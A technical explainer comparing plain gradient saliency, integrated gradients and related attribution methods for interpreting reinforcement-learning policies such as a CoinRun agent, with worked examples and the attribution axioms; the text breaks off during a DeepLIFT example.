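# Integrated gradients versus saliency maps for analysing neural network policies, and what they cost

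## Policies, value functions and plain gradient saliency

Attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image, a number for how much it contributed. The simplest method, plain gradient saliency, uses the derivative of the output at the input itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual one and takes many times as much computation. Researchers first tried both methods mainly on classifiers, which label images or text, and later applied them to policies, the networks that choose actions for game-playing programs and robots. Whether the extra computation gives a more robust explanation of a policy depends a good deal on how robustness is defined.

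Policies usually come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, which returns a new observation and sometimes a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to reward more likely.

### A policy that plays CoinRun

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game with randomly generated levels, in which a small character has to get past saws, lava and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far end. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with a fairly small network to play it. At every time step, the network receives one observation, a 64 by 64 pixel picture of the game with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total. The network has no memory of earlier frames, and a still picture does not normally show motion, so the game shows the character's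 speed in two small squares in the top left corner.

The last layer of the network has ten units. Nine of them produce logits, one for each action available to the agent: four directions, two diagonal jumps and three actions that happen to do nothing. A logit is an unnormalised score and can be any real number. To turn the logits z into probabilities, the agent applies the softmax function,

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b),

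where s is the observation, a is an action and the sum runs over all actions. The mapping π from observations to action probabilities is the policy. Suppose there were only three actions, with logits of 2 for moving right, 1 for jumping and 0 for standing still. The probabilities would come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would change nothing, since only the differences between them count. The agent then draws its action at random from this distribution, so it will now and then do something that its own policy rates as unlikely. (A robot with continuous motor commands needs a slightly different design, in which the network outputs a number for each command directly, or the mean of a distribution over it.)

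The tenth unit produces the value function. It estimates the return, meaning the sum of all future rewards with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ],

where r₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. CoinRun pays one fixed reward, for the coin, and Hilton and colleagues set γ to 0.999. The value output is therefore an estimate of the probability that the agent will finish the level, shaded down a little for delay: a coin that is certain but 200 steps away counts for about 0.82 of a coin in hand.

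The training algorithm uses the value output to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The value output doesn't choose actions, so the trained agent could play without it. It is still appealing to explain, because it shares most of its layers with the policy and is a single number with an easy meaning. However, an explanation of the value output concerns the network's forecast, which can change without the policy changing. For example, a coin coming into view might raise the forecast sharply without affecting the choice between running and jumping.

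### From a gradient to a saliency map

When one of the 12,288 input numbers increases slightly and the others stay fixed, an output such as the logit for jumping may change. The change in the logit divided by the change in the input approaches the partial derivative of the logit with respect to that input as the input change shrinks towards zero. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives, one per input number.

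Nudging every input in turn would take 12,289 runs of the network for a single frame. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes weight updates during training, gets all the derivatives from one forward pass and one backward pass. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden unit that computes h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and a logit z = 3h. At the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, the forward pass gives h = 1 and z = 3. The backward pass starts at the output, where z changes by 3 for each unit change in h. In turn, h changes by 2 for each unit change in x₁ and by −1 for each unit change in x₂. Multiplying along each route gives a derivative of 6 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. Raising x₁ to 1.01 confirms the first of these, since z rises to 3.06. In a large network, the backward pass does the same layer by layer, adding up the contributions from the routes that meet at each unit. The amount of computation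 does not depend on how many of the input derivatives are needed, but it does depend on the number of outputs, because each of the nine logits needs its own backward pass.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient into an image. They began with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is wᵀI + b for an image I, so the size of each weight in w shows how much the matching pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a particular image I₀, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score at I₀. They took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, which gave a map the same size as the original image. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most. They credited earlier work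 on Bayesian classification with a similar technique.

They also used the bright regions of the maps as a starting point for cutting objects out of photographs in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network was trained without object locations, and the method placed the object wrongly in 46.4% of cases. The winning entry, which did train on object locations, had an error of 29.9%. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are in a picture, but a localisation score does not measure whether they also show what the network relied on.

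Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the unnormalised class score instead of the softmax probability, because a class probability can rise when only the other scores change. The same reasoning applies directly to policies. In the example with three actions, lowering the logit for jumping from 1 to 0 raises the probability of moving right from 0.67 to 0.79, although the logit for moving right stays the same.

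Two years later, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) applied gradient saliency to reinforcement learning in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network for Atari games has two branches. One estimates the value of the current situation, and the other estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better that action is than the policy's average. To see what the branches had learned, Wang and colleagues computed the absolute gradients of the value and of the top-rated action's advantage with respect to the input frames, and overlaid each in red on the game picture. In the driving game Enduro, the value map was bright along the road, at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score display. The advantage map stayed almost dark while the road was clear and lit up when a car was directly ahead. This makes sense because steering hardly matters on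 an empty road, but the interpretation rests on two hand-picked frames.

Later writers have tended to be unclear about which outputs Wang and colleagues took the gradient of. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), for example, describes the method as the Jacobian of the output logits (the table of derivatives of several outputs with respect to all inputs). The 2015 network produced estimates of future reward, not policy logits, and the agent took the action with the highest estimate. The name "Jacobian saliency" has persisted, and it now covers plain gradients of policy logits too.

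### What an attribution claims

A gradient measures how sensitive a score is to each input, which is not quite the same as how much each input contributes to the score. For example, the linear score 6x₁ − 3x₂ has gradient (6, −3) everywhere, so a saliency map ranks x₁ first. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1, the score is −2.4. Compared with the score of 0 when both inputs are 0, x₁ contributes 0.6 and x₂ contributes −3, so x₂ has the larger contribution in magnitude.

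Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution for a network F, an input x and a baseline x′ as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of the feature xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to x′. The baseline represents absence. For example, people who blame an accident on an icy road are comparing it with a dry one. For a photograph, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image as the baseline. Plain saliency has no baseline and usually no sign, so it is an attribution only in a loose sense. For the value output of the CoinRun network, Hilton and colleagues describe positive attributions as good news, because they mark what raised the estimated chance of reaching the coin, and negative attributions as bad news, because they mark what lowered it.

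Deep networks have no reference attributions to check a method against. If a map highlights the sky above a saw, the method may have failed, or the network may really have used the sky. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably separate the network's errors from the method's, so they argued from axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution should have.

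### How a policy differs from a classifier

In code, a policy with discrete actions is nearly the same as a classifier. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, explains that both are built with the same layers and end with logits and a softmax. Any attribution method that runs on one will therefore run on the other.

Unlike an image classifier, an agent influences its own later inputs. An agent that jumps too early sees a different next frame from one that waits, and twenty steps later it may be in a part of the level that the other never reached. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) describe this as a causal chain in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. The game renders its hidden state, the positions and speeds of everything in it, as pixels. The network turns the pixels into logits, the logits determine an action, and many rounds of this add up to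 behaviour. A saliency map covers only the step from pixels to logits, at one moment.

People who ask why an agent did something often want more than that link. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish the agent's behaviour (which action it takes), the outcome (the return it actually collects) and the prediction (an estimate of that return, perhaps from the agent's own value function). They fault earlier work for mixing these up, and show that earlier explanations based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, left outcomes unexplained. Gradients also leave outcomes unexplained, because the outcome depends partly on the game, and ordinary backpropagation through the policy network does not pass through the game. It does reach the policy logits and the value output, which are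 both inside the network.

If there is a saw in the agent's path, its pixels may raise the logit for jumping and lower the value estimate, and one backward pass for each output will show this. Measuring how much seeing the saw improves the agent's actual chance of finishing the level requires knowing what would happen if the agent acted without that information. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beechey and Şimşek define this effect using the expected return when some features are hidden from the policy in one situation and it acts normally everywhere else. Computing this exactly for every situation and every subset of features is infeasible in all but small games, so they train additional networks to approximate it.

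Researchers also have to choose which frames to explain. If every action in a frame leads to the same outcome, even an accurate map of it explains a decision that did not matter. Cheng and colleagues class gradient saliency and integrated gradients as feature-level methods, which rank parts of an observation. They distinguish these from state-level methods, which are used to find the decisive moments in a whole run.

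### Four senses of "robust"

The claim that integrated gradients are more robust than plain saliency can mean at least four things, each supported by a different kind of evidence.

An attribution method is robust to flat regions if it still credits the features that produced an output after that output has stopped changing. A logit may have risen steeply as a saw came into view and then levelled off, so the gradient at the current frame is close to zero even though the saw caused the rise. Plain gradients therefore violate an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity: if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the output differs too, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

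Robustness to implementation means that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions, even if their layers are arranged differently. Plain gradients have this property because a function's derivative does not depend on how the function is written, and integrated gradients inherit it. This is an advantage of integrated gradients over some methods, such as DeepLIFT, that replace derivatives with finite differences at each layer, but not over plain gradients.

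In everyday use "robust" more often refers to small changes of the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, ask that similar inputs have similar explanations, and measure the failure to do so by the largest value of

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

over all inputs y close to x, where f(x) is the explanation of x. In one of their examples, an image classifier labels two nearly indistinguishable photographs of a dog as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, and the two plain saliency maps look nothing alike. Integrated gradients are not immune. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, shifted every pixel of 512 photographs up or down at random by a small fixed amount. At a shift of 8 units, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels kept their place among the top 1,000, and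 this held for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients alike. When Ghorbani and colleagues designed the changes deliberately to distort the map, integrated gradients proved the hardest of the three to disturb.

Instability of this kind may not be a fault in the method. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a saliency map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, so the maps for two neighbouring inputs can both be correct if the sensitivity changes abruptly between them. Someone debugging a network may want to know about such changes, but they are noise to someone who wants a general account of what the network uses. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an explanation for this second purpose may need to be steadier than the network it explains. These experiments used classifiers of still images. The problem is likely to come up constantly with a policy, since consecutive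 game frames often differ by only a few pixels.

The remaining sense of robustness is whether an attribution supports conclusions about behaviour, and no property of the formula guarantees this. An attribution might account exactly for the jump logit at one frame, but the claim "the agent has learned to avoid saws" covers thousands of other frames, many of which the agent has not yet encountered. Testing that claim requires changing the game, for example by moving the saw, and watching what the agent does. Atrey and colleagues checked how often researchers had run such experiments. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that rested on some kind of saliency map. Plain gradient maps supported 21 of the claims, 19 of which proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and none of the 21 came with an experiment to check it.

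## Where a plain gradient gives the wrong answer

A saliency map can give a feature no credit at all if the output has stopped responding to it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The rectified linear unit, a standard part of image networks, computes ReLU(u) = max(0, u). A network with a single input x and one hidden unit can compute f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at the baseline, x = 0, to 1 at x = 1. Beyond that point 1 − x is negative, so the hidden unit stays at 0 and the output stays at 1. The derivative at the actual input, x = 2, is therefore 0, and plain saliency gives x a score of 0 even though changing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This violates the sensitivity axiom. Such flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs when a jump logit has levelled off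 with a saw in full view.

Two features can also saturate an output together. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the DeepLIFT paper, gives an example in which the output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. With both inputs at 1, both derivatives are zero. Setting either input to 0 still leaves the output at 1, so removing one feature at a time does not reveal the dependence either. An agent with two saws ahead might behave like this if it jumps for either one.

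### Confident policies

A policy has an additional flat region at the very end of the network, in the softmax. With two actions, the probability p of the preferred one depends only on d, the difference between the two logits:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), and dp/dd = p(1 − p).

The derivative of p, the probability of the preferred action, with respect to its log-odds d is p(1 − p). At d = 0 the agent is undecided and this derivative is 0.25. At d = 8, p is 0.9997 and the derivative is about 0.0003, some 750 times smaller. By the chain rule, the derivative of p with respect to any pixel is p(1 − p) times the derivative of d with respect to that pixel, so even a pixel that strongly affects d gets a tiny score when the policy is confident.

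With exactly two actions, the softmax shrinks every pixel's derivative in a frame by the same factor, so the ranking of pixels stays the same and a map rescaled to full brightness looks identical to the map for d. The shrinkage distorts comparisons and averages across frames, because frames where the agent was undecided outweigh those where it was sure. With more actions, the derivative of p mostly reflects the contrast between the preferred action and its most probable alternatives, so the ranking of pixels can also change when those alternatives change.

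This degree of confidence is common in at least one kind of policy, the language model, whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues had the reasoning model Qwen3-8B write over a million tokens of answers to competition mathematics problems. For each token they computed the entropy −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model is certain. It was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens, which implies that the preferred token had a probability above 0.998. These tokens mostly completed a word, a formula or a piece of code, while words like "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could branch, had high entropy. So in text, the softmax mainly flattens the gradient at routine choices. This may not be true in games, where an agent could be just as certain about a jump that saves it.

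### Flat regions inside the network

Differentiating the logit instead of the probability removes the factor p(1 − p), but saturation can still occur, as it does in the function f above, which has no softmax.

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They took 30 random photographs and raised the brightness of each from black to its normal level. The probability of the top class levelled off for all 30, usually at about a fifth of normal brightness, even when the final probability was well below 1. The logits and the activations of the intermediate layers levelled off too. Sundararajan et al. hypothesise that gradients are large while a network is still learning a feature and shrink once typical inputs are far from the decision boundary. If so, well-trained policies should be among the worst affected.

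One of their photographs shows what this does to a saliency map. The network labelled it "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but the pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction did not depend on them. Across 150 photographs, deleting the 5,000 top-ranked pixels lowered the score more when integrated gradients were used for the ranking than when plain gradients were. This is weaker evidence, because photographs with deleted pixels look unlike anything in the training data, which alone may lower the score.

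As *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out, a ReLU with an output of zero passes no gradient back, even though the fact that it is off can carry information. For example, a unit might activate only when an enemy is in view, and its activation might lower the logit for running. When no enemy is in view, the unit is off, which is part of why the agent runs, but the gradient through it is zero.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, have further softmax functions inside them. Each attention layer scores the positions in the text, turns the scores a into weights s with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the values stored at those positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient of an output logit z with respect to one score:

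∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k),

where g_k is the derivative of z with respect to the weight s_k. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the first score moves weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the average does not change and the gradient is zero. The same is true of the second score. Lowering both scores far enough moves the weight to the third position, and the average falls from 1 to 0. Edin and colleagues found near-cancellations of this kind in every input they tested, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

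*AtP* (2024) recomputes the attention softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network, which greatly reduced the number of important components that the gradient missed. The problem remains, and *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) lists missed causes as the main practical weakness of gradient-based attribution in language models.

### Gradients that jump between neighbouring inputs

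Outside flat regions, a gradient can change too quickly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant as long as the same units are on and jumps when a unit switches on or off. For example, an output could have a derivative of 10 between x = 0.50 and x = 0.51 and 0 on either side. The output would rise by only 0.1 across that interval, but moving x from 0.499 to 0.501 would change its saliency score from 0 to 10.

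In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the jumps build up with depth. They took networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient looked like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L for a unit L layers from the output, which is about 0.001 at ten layers. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, slow this decline considerably. With suitable rescaling, the predicted correlation is about 0.7 even at 100 layers.

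These results are for untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken with training. Many game-playing policies also have only a few layers. The theorem therefore explains how noisy gradients can arise, but not how noisy they are in a given trained policy.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give some direct evidence from a trained classifier in *SmoothGrad*. They changed a photograph's pixel values gradually in a random direction, by so little that the final image looked the same as the original to a human. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

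### Multiplying by the input, or averaging over noise

The attempted fix that needs the least computation is gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. *Not Just a Black Box* describes the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear function. For f at x = 2, the true change is 1, but the derivative is 0, so the product is 2 × 0 = 0.

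Multiplying the gradient by the input can also overstate the input's effect. Edin and colleagues give the example of an attention score computed as the product of 4X and 5X. At X = 3 the score is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The derivative at X = 3 is 120, so gradient × input gives 360, twice the true change. In images, Smilkov and colleagues note, black usually has the value 0, so gradient × input gives a black ball on a white background no credit, however much the network relies on it.

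How much integrated gradients improve on gradient × input varies between experiments. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes small recurrent networks with adjustable saturation. Saturation affected integrated gradients much less than gradient × input in these networks. Edin and colleagues compared the two methods on seven language models answering yes-or-no reading questions, measuring how much the prediction weakened after removing the words each method ranked highest. Integrated gradients scored higher on five of the seven models, with 0.51 against 0.09 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. But on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, integrated gradients scored 0.00 and gradient × input scored 0.27.

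SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, is aimed at noise. It adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time, and averages the results:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²),

where M is the plain gradient and σ is the size of the noise. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. Averaging cancels jumps that occur over distances much shorter than σ. In 200 random photographs, they found the resulting maps more coherent than those from either plain or integrated gradients. They judged this by eye, and a map can look tidy without being accurate.

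SmoothGrad helps with saturation only if the noise reaches past the flat region. In the one-variable example, if x ranges from 0 to 2, noise of 20% of the range means σ = 0.4. Starting from x = 2, a sample has to land below 1, which is 2.5 standard deviations away, to have a nonzero derivative. About 0.6% of samples do, so the expected score is 0.006, and nearly three out of four runs with 50 samples would give exactly zero. Features that cover many pixels can be even harder to move out of saturation, because independent noise partly cancels within them. The average of 100 pixels varies only a tenth as much as each pixel.

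Adding more noise would sample inputs further from the original, but some of those inputs could never occur. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to samples outside the valid range of pixel values, and reports a proportion as high as 12.6%.

### Perturbation saliency on Atari games

In reinforcement learning, the best-known response to poor gradient maps was to stop using gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) wrote that plain gradient maps had been the main way of visualising such agents and generally gave poor pictures. Their evidence was a side-by-side comparison of images, not a measurement. They suggested that changing a game frame in the direction of the gradient tends to make it less realistic, through changes that have no physical meaning.

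They replaced the infinitesimal change with a visible one. To score location (i, j) in a frame I, they blurred the area around it and measured how much the logits moved:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out over several pixels, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and π_u is the list of logits. They made a second map from the squared change in the value estimate. They found that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities, as one would expect from softmax saturation. Scoring every fifth pixel in each direction across an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 forward passes, one per blurred frame.

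Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on six games: Pong, Space Invaders, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While it lined up this shot, the saliency map was bright at the agent's own paddle and almost dark at the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that worked against a predictable opponent. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the maps and did not test it by changing how the ball behaved. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of the games where their agents played badly, the maps were bright along the corridors and dark at the ghosts. This led them to notice that the agent received no penalty for being caught.

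Greydanus and colleagues' most convincing test had a known answer. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the frames, encoding an expert agent's move, and trained one set of agents with correct hints and another with random ones. The two sets looked alike in play, but the saliency maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. In a further test, 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout and judged which was more robust. The share who picked the agent trained with random hints rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. The researchers did not report how plain gradients did on the same test.

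The formula can give a region a high score even when blurring it doesn't change the policy's action probabilities. If the blur adds 5 to each of a policy's three logits, for example, S is 37.5. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) criticised the method on similar grounds, because it adds up changes over all actions instead of focusing on the chosen one. In one of their chess positions, it highlights the white queen, which plays no part in the tactic, because removing the queen makes every move worse. They also gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles. The players solved 57% without a map, 41% with maps from the Greydanus method, and 72% with maps from an alternative that Puri and colleagues designed to be specific to the chosen move. These results measure how useful the maps are to people, which may differ from how faithful they are to the agent.

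Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found computational support for the criticism. Randomising the weights of the output layer changed the Greydanus maps little, and scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this insensitivity. None of the five perturbation methods they compared was consistently best, and the results depended heavily on whether they hid pixels with black or with random colours. Perturbation can also miss redundant causes. If either of two saws is enough to make the agent jump, blurring them one at a time won't reveal that either matters.

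### In defence of the gradient

The derivative is correct in all of these cases. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes between asking what makes an image a car and asking what would make it more or less of a car. Gradients are suited to the second question. If each input's score is its squared derivative, the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they divide up the function's local slope rather than its value. At x = 2, the slope of f is zero, so the score is zero even though the output is 1.

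*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. A gradient map can highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels could reveal more of the rooster and raise the rooster score. The map correctly shows which pixels would change the score, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the network recognised a rooster, since yellow flowers are not evidence of one.

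Some questions about policies are of the second kind. An engineer who wants to know whether slight sensor noise could change a robot's next action needs the local sensitivity, so a near-zero gradient at a probability of 0.9997 is correct and reassuring. But it covers only very small changes, and the gradient does not show how small. In the one-variable example, the derivative is zero at both x = 2 and x = 1.001, but x can fall by 1 before the output begins to drop in the first case and by only 0.001 in the second. Distinguishing these cases, or crediting x with the rise from 0 to 1, requires evaluating the network at other values of x.

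## How integrated gradients are computed, and the axioms they satisfy

Integrated gradients evaluate the gradient at every point on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, instead of only at x. The points on this line are x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. With an all-black baseline, for example, they are copies of the same picture at every brightness from black to normal. Feature i receives the attribution

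IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is a single output of the network, such as a logit or the value estimate.

The integral is the average derivative of F with respect to feature i along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x. This average is a rate, the change in output per unit of the feature. Multiplying it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the feature's change from baseline to input, gives the amount of output attributed to the feature. A feature with the same value in both always gets an attribution of zero.

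For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. (For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points.)

### Why the attributions add up

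The attributions of all features sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

This property is known as completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). When α increases slightly, every feature moves at once, each at its own speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output then changes at the rate

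g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), the total change in output. Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ, so this sum equals the total change in output.

The derivation integrates the derivatives of F, but a ReLU network has kinks where units switch on or off. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. They instead require F to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in the output is never more than some fixed multiple of the change in the input. ReLU networks meet this condition. F must also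 be differentiable at almost every point of the path.

Integrated gradients can be undefined when the line from the baseline to the input runs along a kink in the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Every point on the line has x₁ = x₂, where the maximum has no gradient. Software still returns an answer, because common libraries set the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0, but the answer depends on how the network computes the maximum. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives all the attribution to x₂, while ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it all to x₁. Exact ties like this are unlikely in photographs but plausible in game graphics, where large areas have a single colour.

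### A worked example with two features

Suppose an agent is choosing between jumping and running, and the difference between the two logits is

F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + x₁x₂,

where x₁ measures how close a saw is and x₂ how fast the character is moving. The input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so F rises from 0 to 3. In terms of probabilities, the odds of jumping rather than running go from even to about 20 to 1, since e³ ≈ 20.

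The line from baseline to input consists of the points (2α, α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, plus 1 on the first half of the line, where x₁ is below 1. Its average is therefore ∫₀¹ α dα + ½ = 1. Multiplying this by 2, the distance x₁ moves, gives x₁ an attribution of 2. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁ = 2α, which also averages 1, and x₂ moves a distance of 1, so its attribution is 1.

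| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient at (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | not meaningful |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The plain gradient ranks x₂ first, whereas integrated gradients rank x₁ first. Gradient × input makes two errors that partly cancel. It omits the 1 contributed by min(x₁, 1), because that term has saturated at the input. It also counts the 2 contributed by x₁x₂ twice, because it assigns the full 2 to each factor. Integrated gradients assign 1 to each.

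Although x₂ has an attribution of 1, setting it to 0 lowers F by 2, from 3 to 1. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers F by 3. The two drops sum to 5, more than the whole output, because removing either feature eliminates the product. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, studied this mismatch using a property they call sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every group of n features, the group's attributions sum to the drop in output when all n are set to the baseline. Integrated gradients have it when n is the total number of features, and removing one feature at a time has it for n = 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared has it for every n unless the network behaves linearly, since one number per feature can't describe how features act together.

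### What each axiom requires, and why

Sensitivity (a) requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output changes, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. This is reasonable because nothing else can account for the change. Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom because unchanged features get zero attribution, so by completeness the changed feature gets the entire difference in output.

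Sensitivity (b), also called the dummy axiom, requires a feature to get zero attribution if F does not depend on it. For example, if an agent ignores the score display, its map should not highlight that display. Integrated gradients satisfy the axiom because the derivative with respect to such a feature is zero everywhere on the line, so its average is also zero.

Implementation invariance is desirable because a network usually has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs could arrive at different weights that compute the same function. The two agents would then behave identically in every situation, and any difference in their attributions would reflect their implementation rather than their behaviour.

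Linearity means that if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For a policy, subtracting the attributions for the running logit from those for the jumping logit gives the attributions for the choice between running and jumping, with no new computation. In the worked example, min(x₁, 1) alone gives (1, 0) and x₁x₂ alone gives (1, 1), which sum to (2, 1). Logit attributions cannot be combined in this way to get attributions for action probabilities, because the softmax is not linear.

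Completeness puts the attributions in the same units as the output. In the example, the saw's nearness accounts for 2 of the 3 units by which the log-odds of jumping rose. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this most useful when the output matters as a number and not only for choosing the highest-scoring option, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. By that reasoning, it suits the value function even better than the logits. Completeness is a weak requirement by itself, because a rule that assigned the whole difference in output to the top left pixel of every frame would satisfy it.

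Symmetry preservation applies to two features whose values can be swapped without ever changing the output of F. If the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions. For example, if a robot uses only the sum of two sensor readings, and the two sensors have the same reading and the same baseline value, they must get equal credit.

### How gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP break the axioms

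Plain gradients violate sensitivity (a), as f shows, and completeness. They satisfy the other four axioms as long as the saliency map keeps the sign of each gradient. Most saliency maps take absolute values, so they violate linearity too.

DeepLIFT avoids flat regions by taking one large step instead of many small ones. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records what every unit computes in each case. On the way back through the network, it replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity with the ratio

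(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄),

where z is the number entering the nonlinearity f for the actual input and z̄ is the corresponding number for the baseline. Multiplying the result by x − x′ gives the attributions. This is the "Rescale" version of the method, as Ancona and colleagues formulate it.

Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance, using two small networks:

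A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

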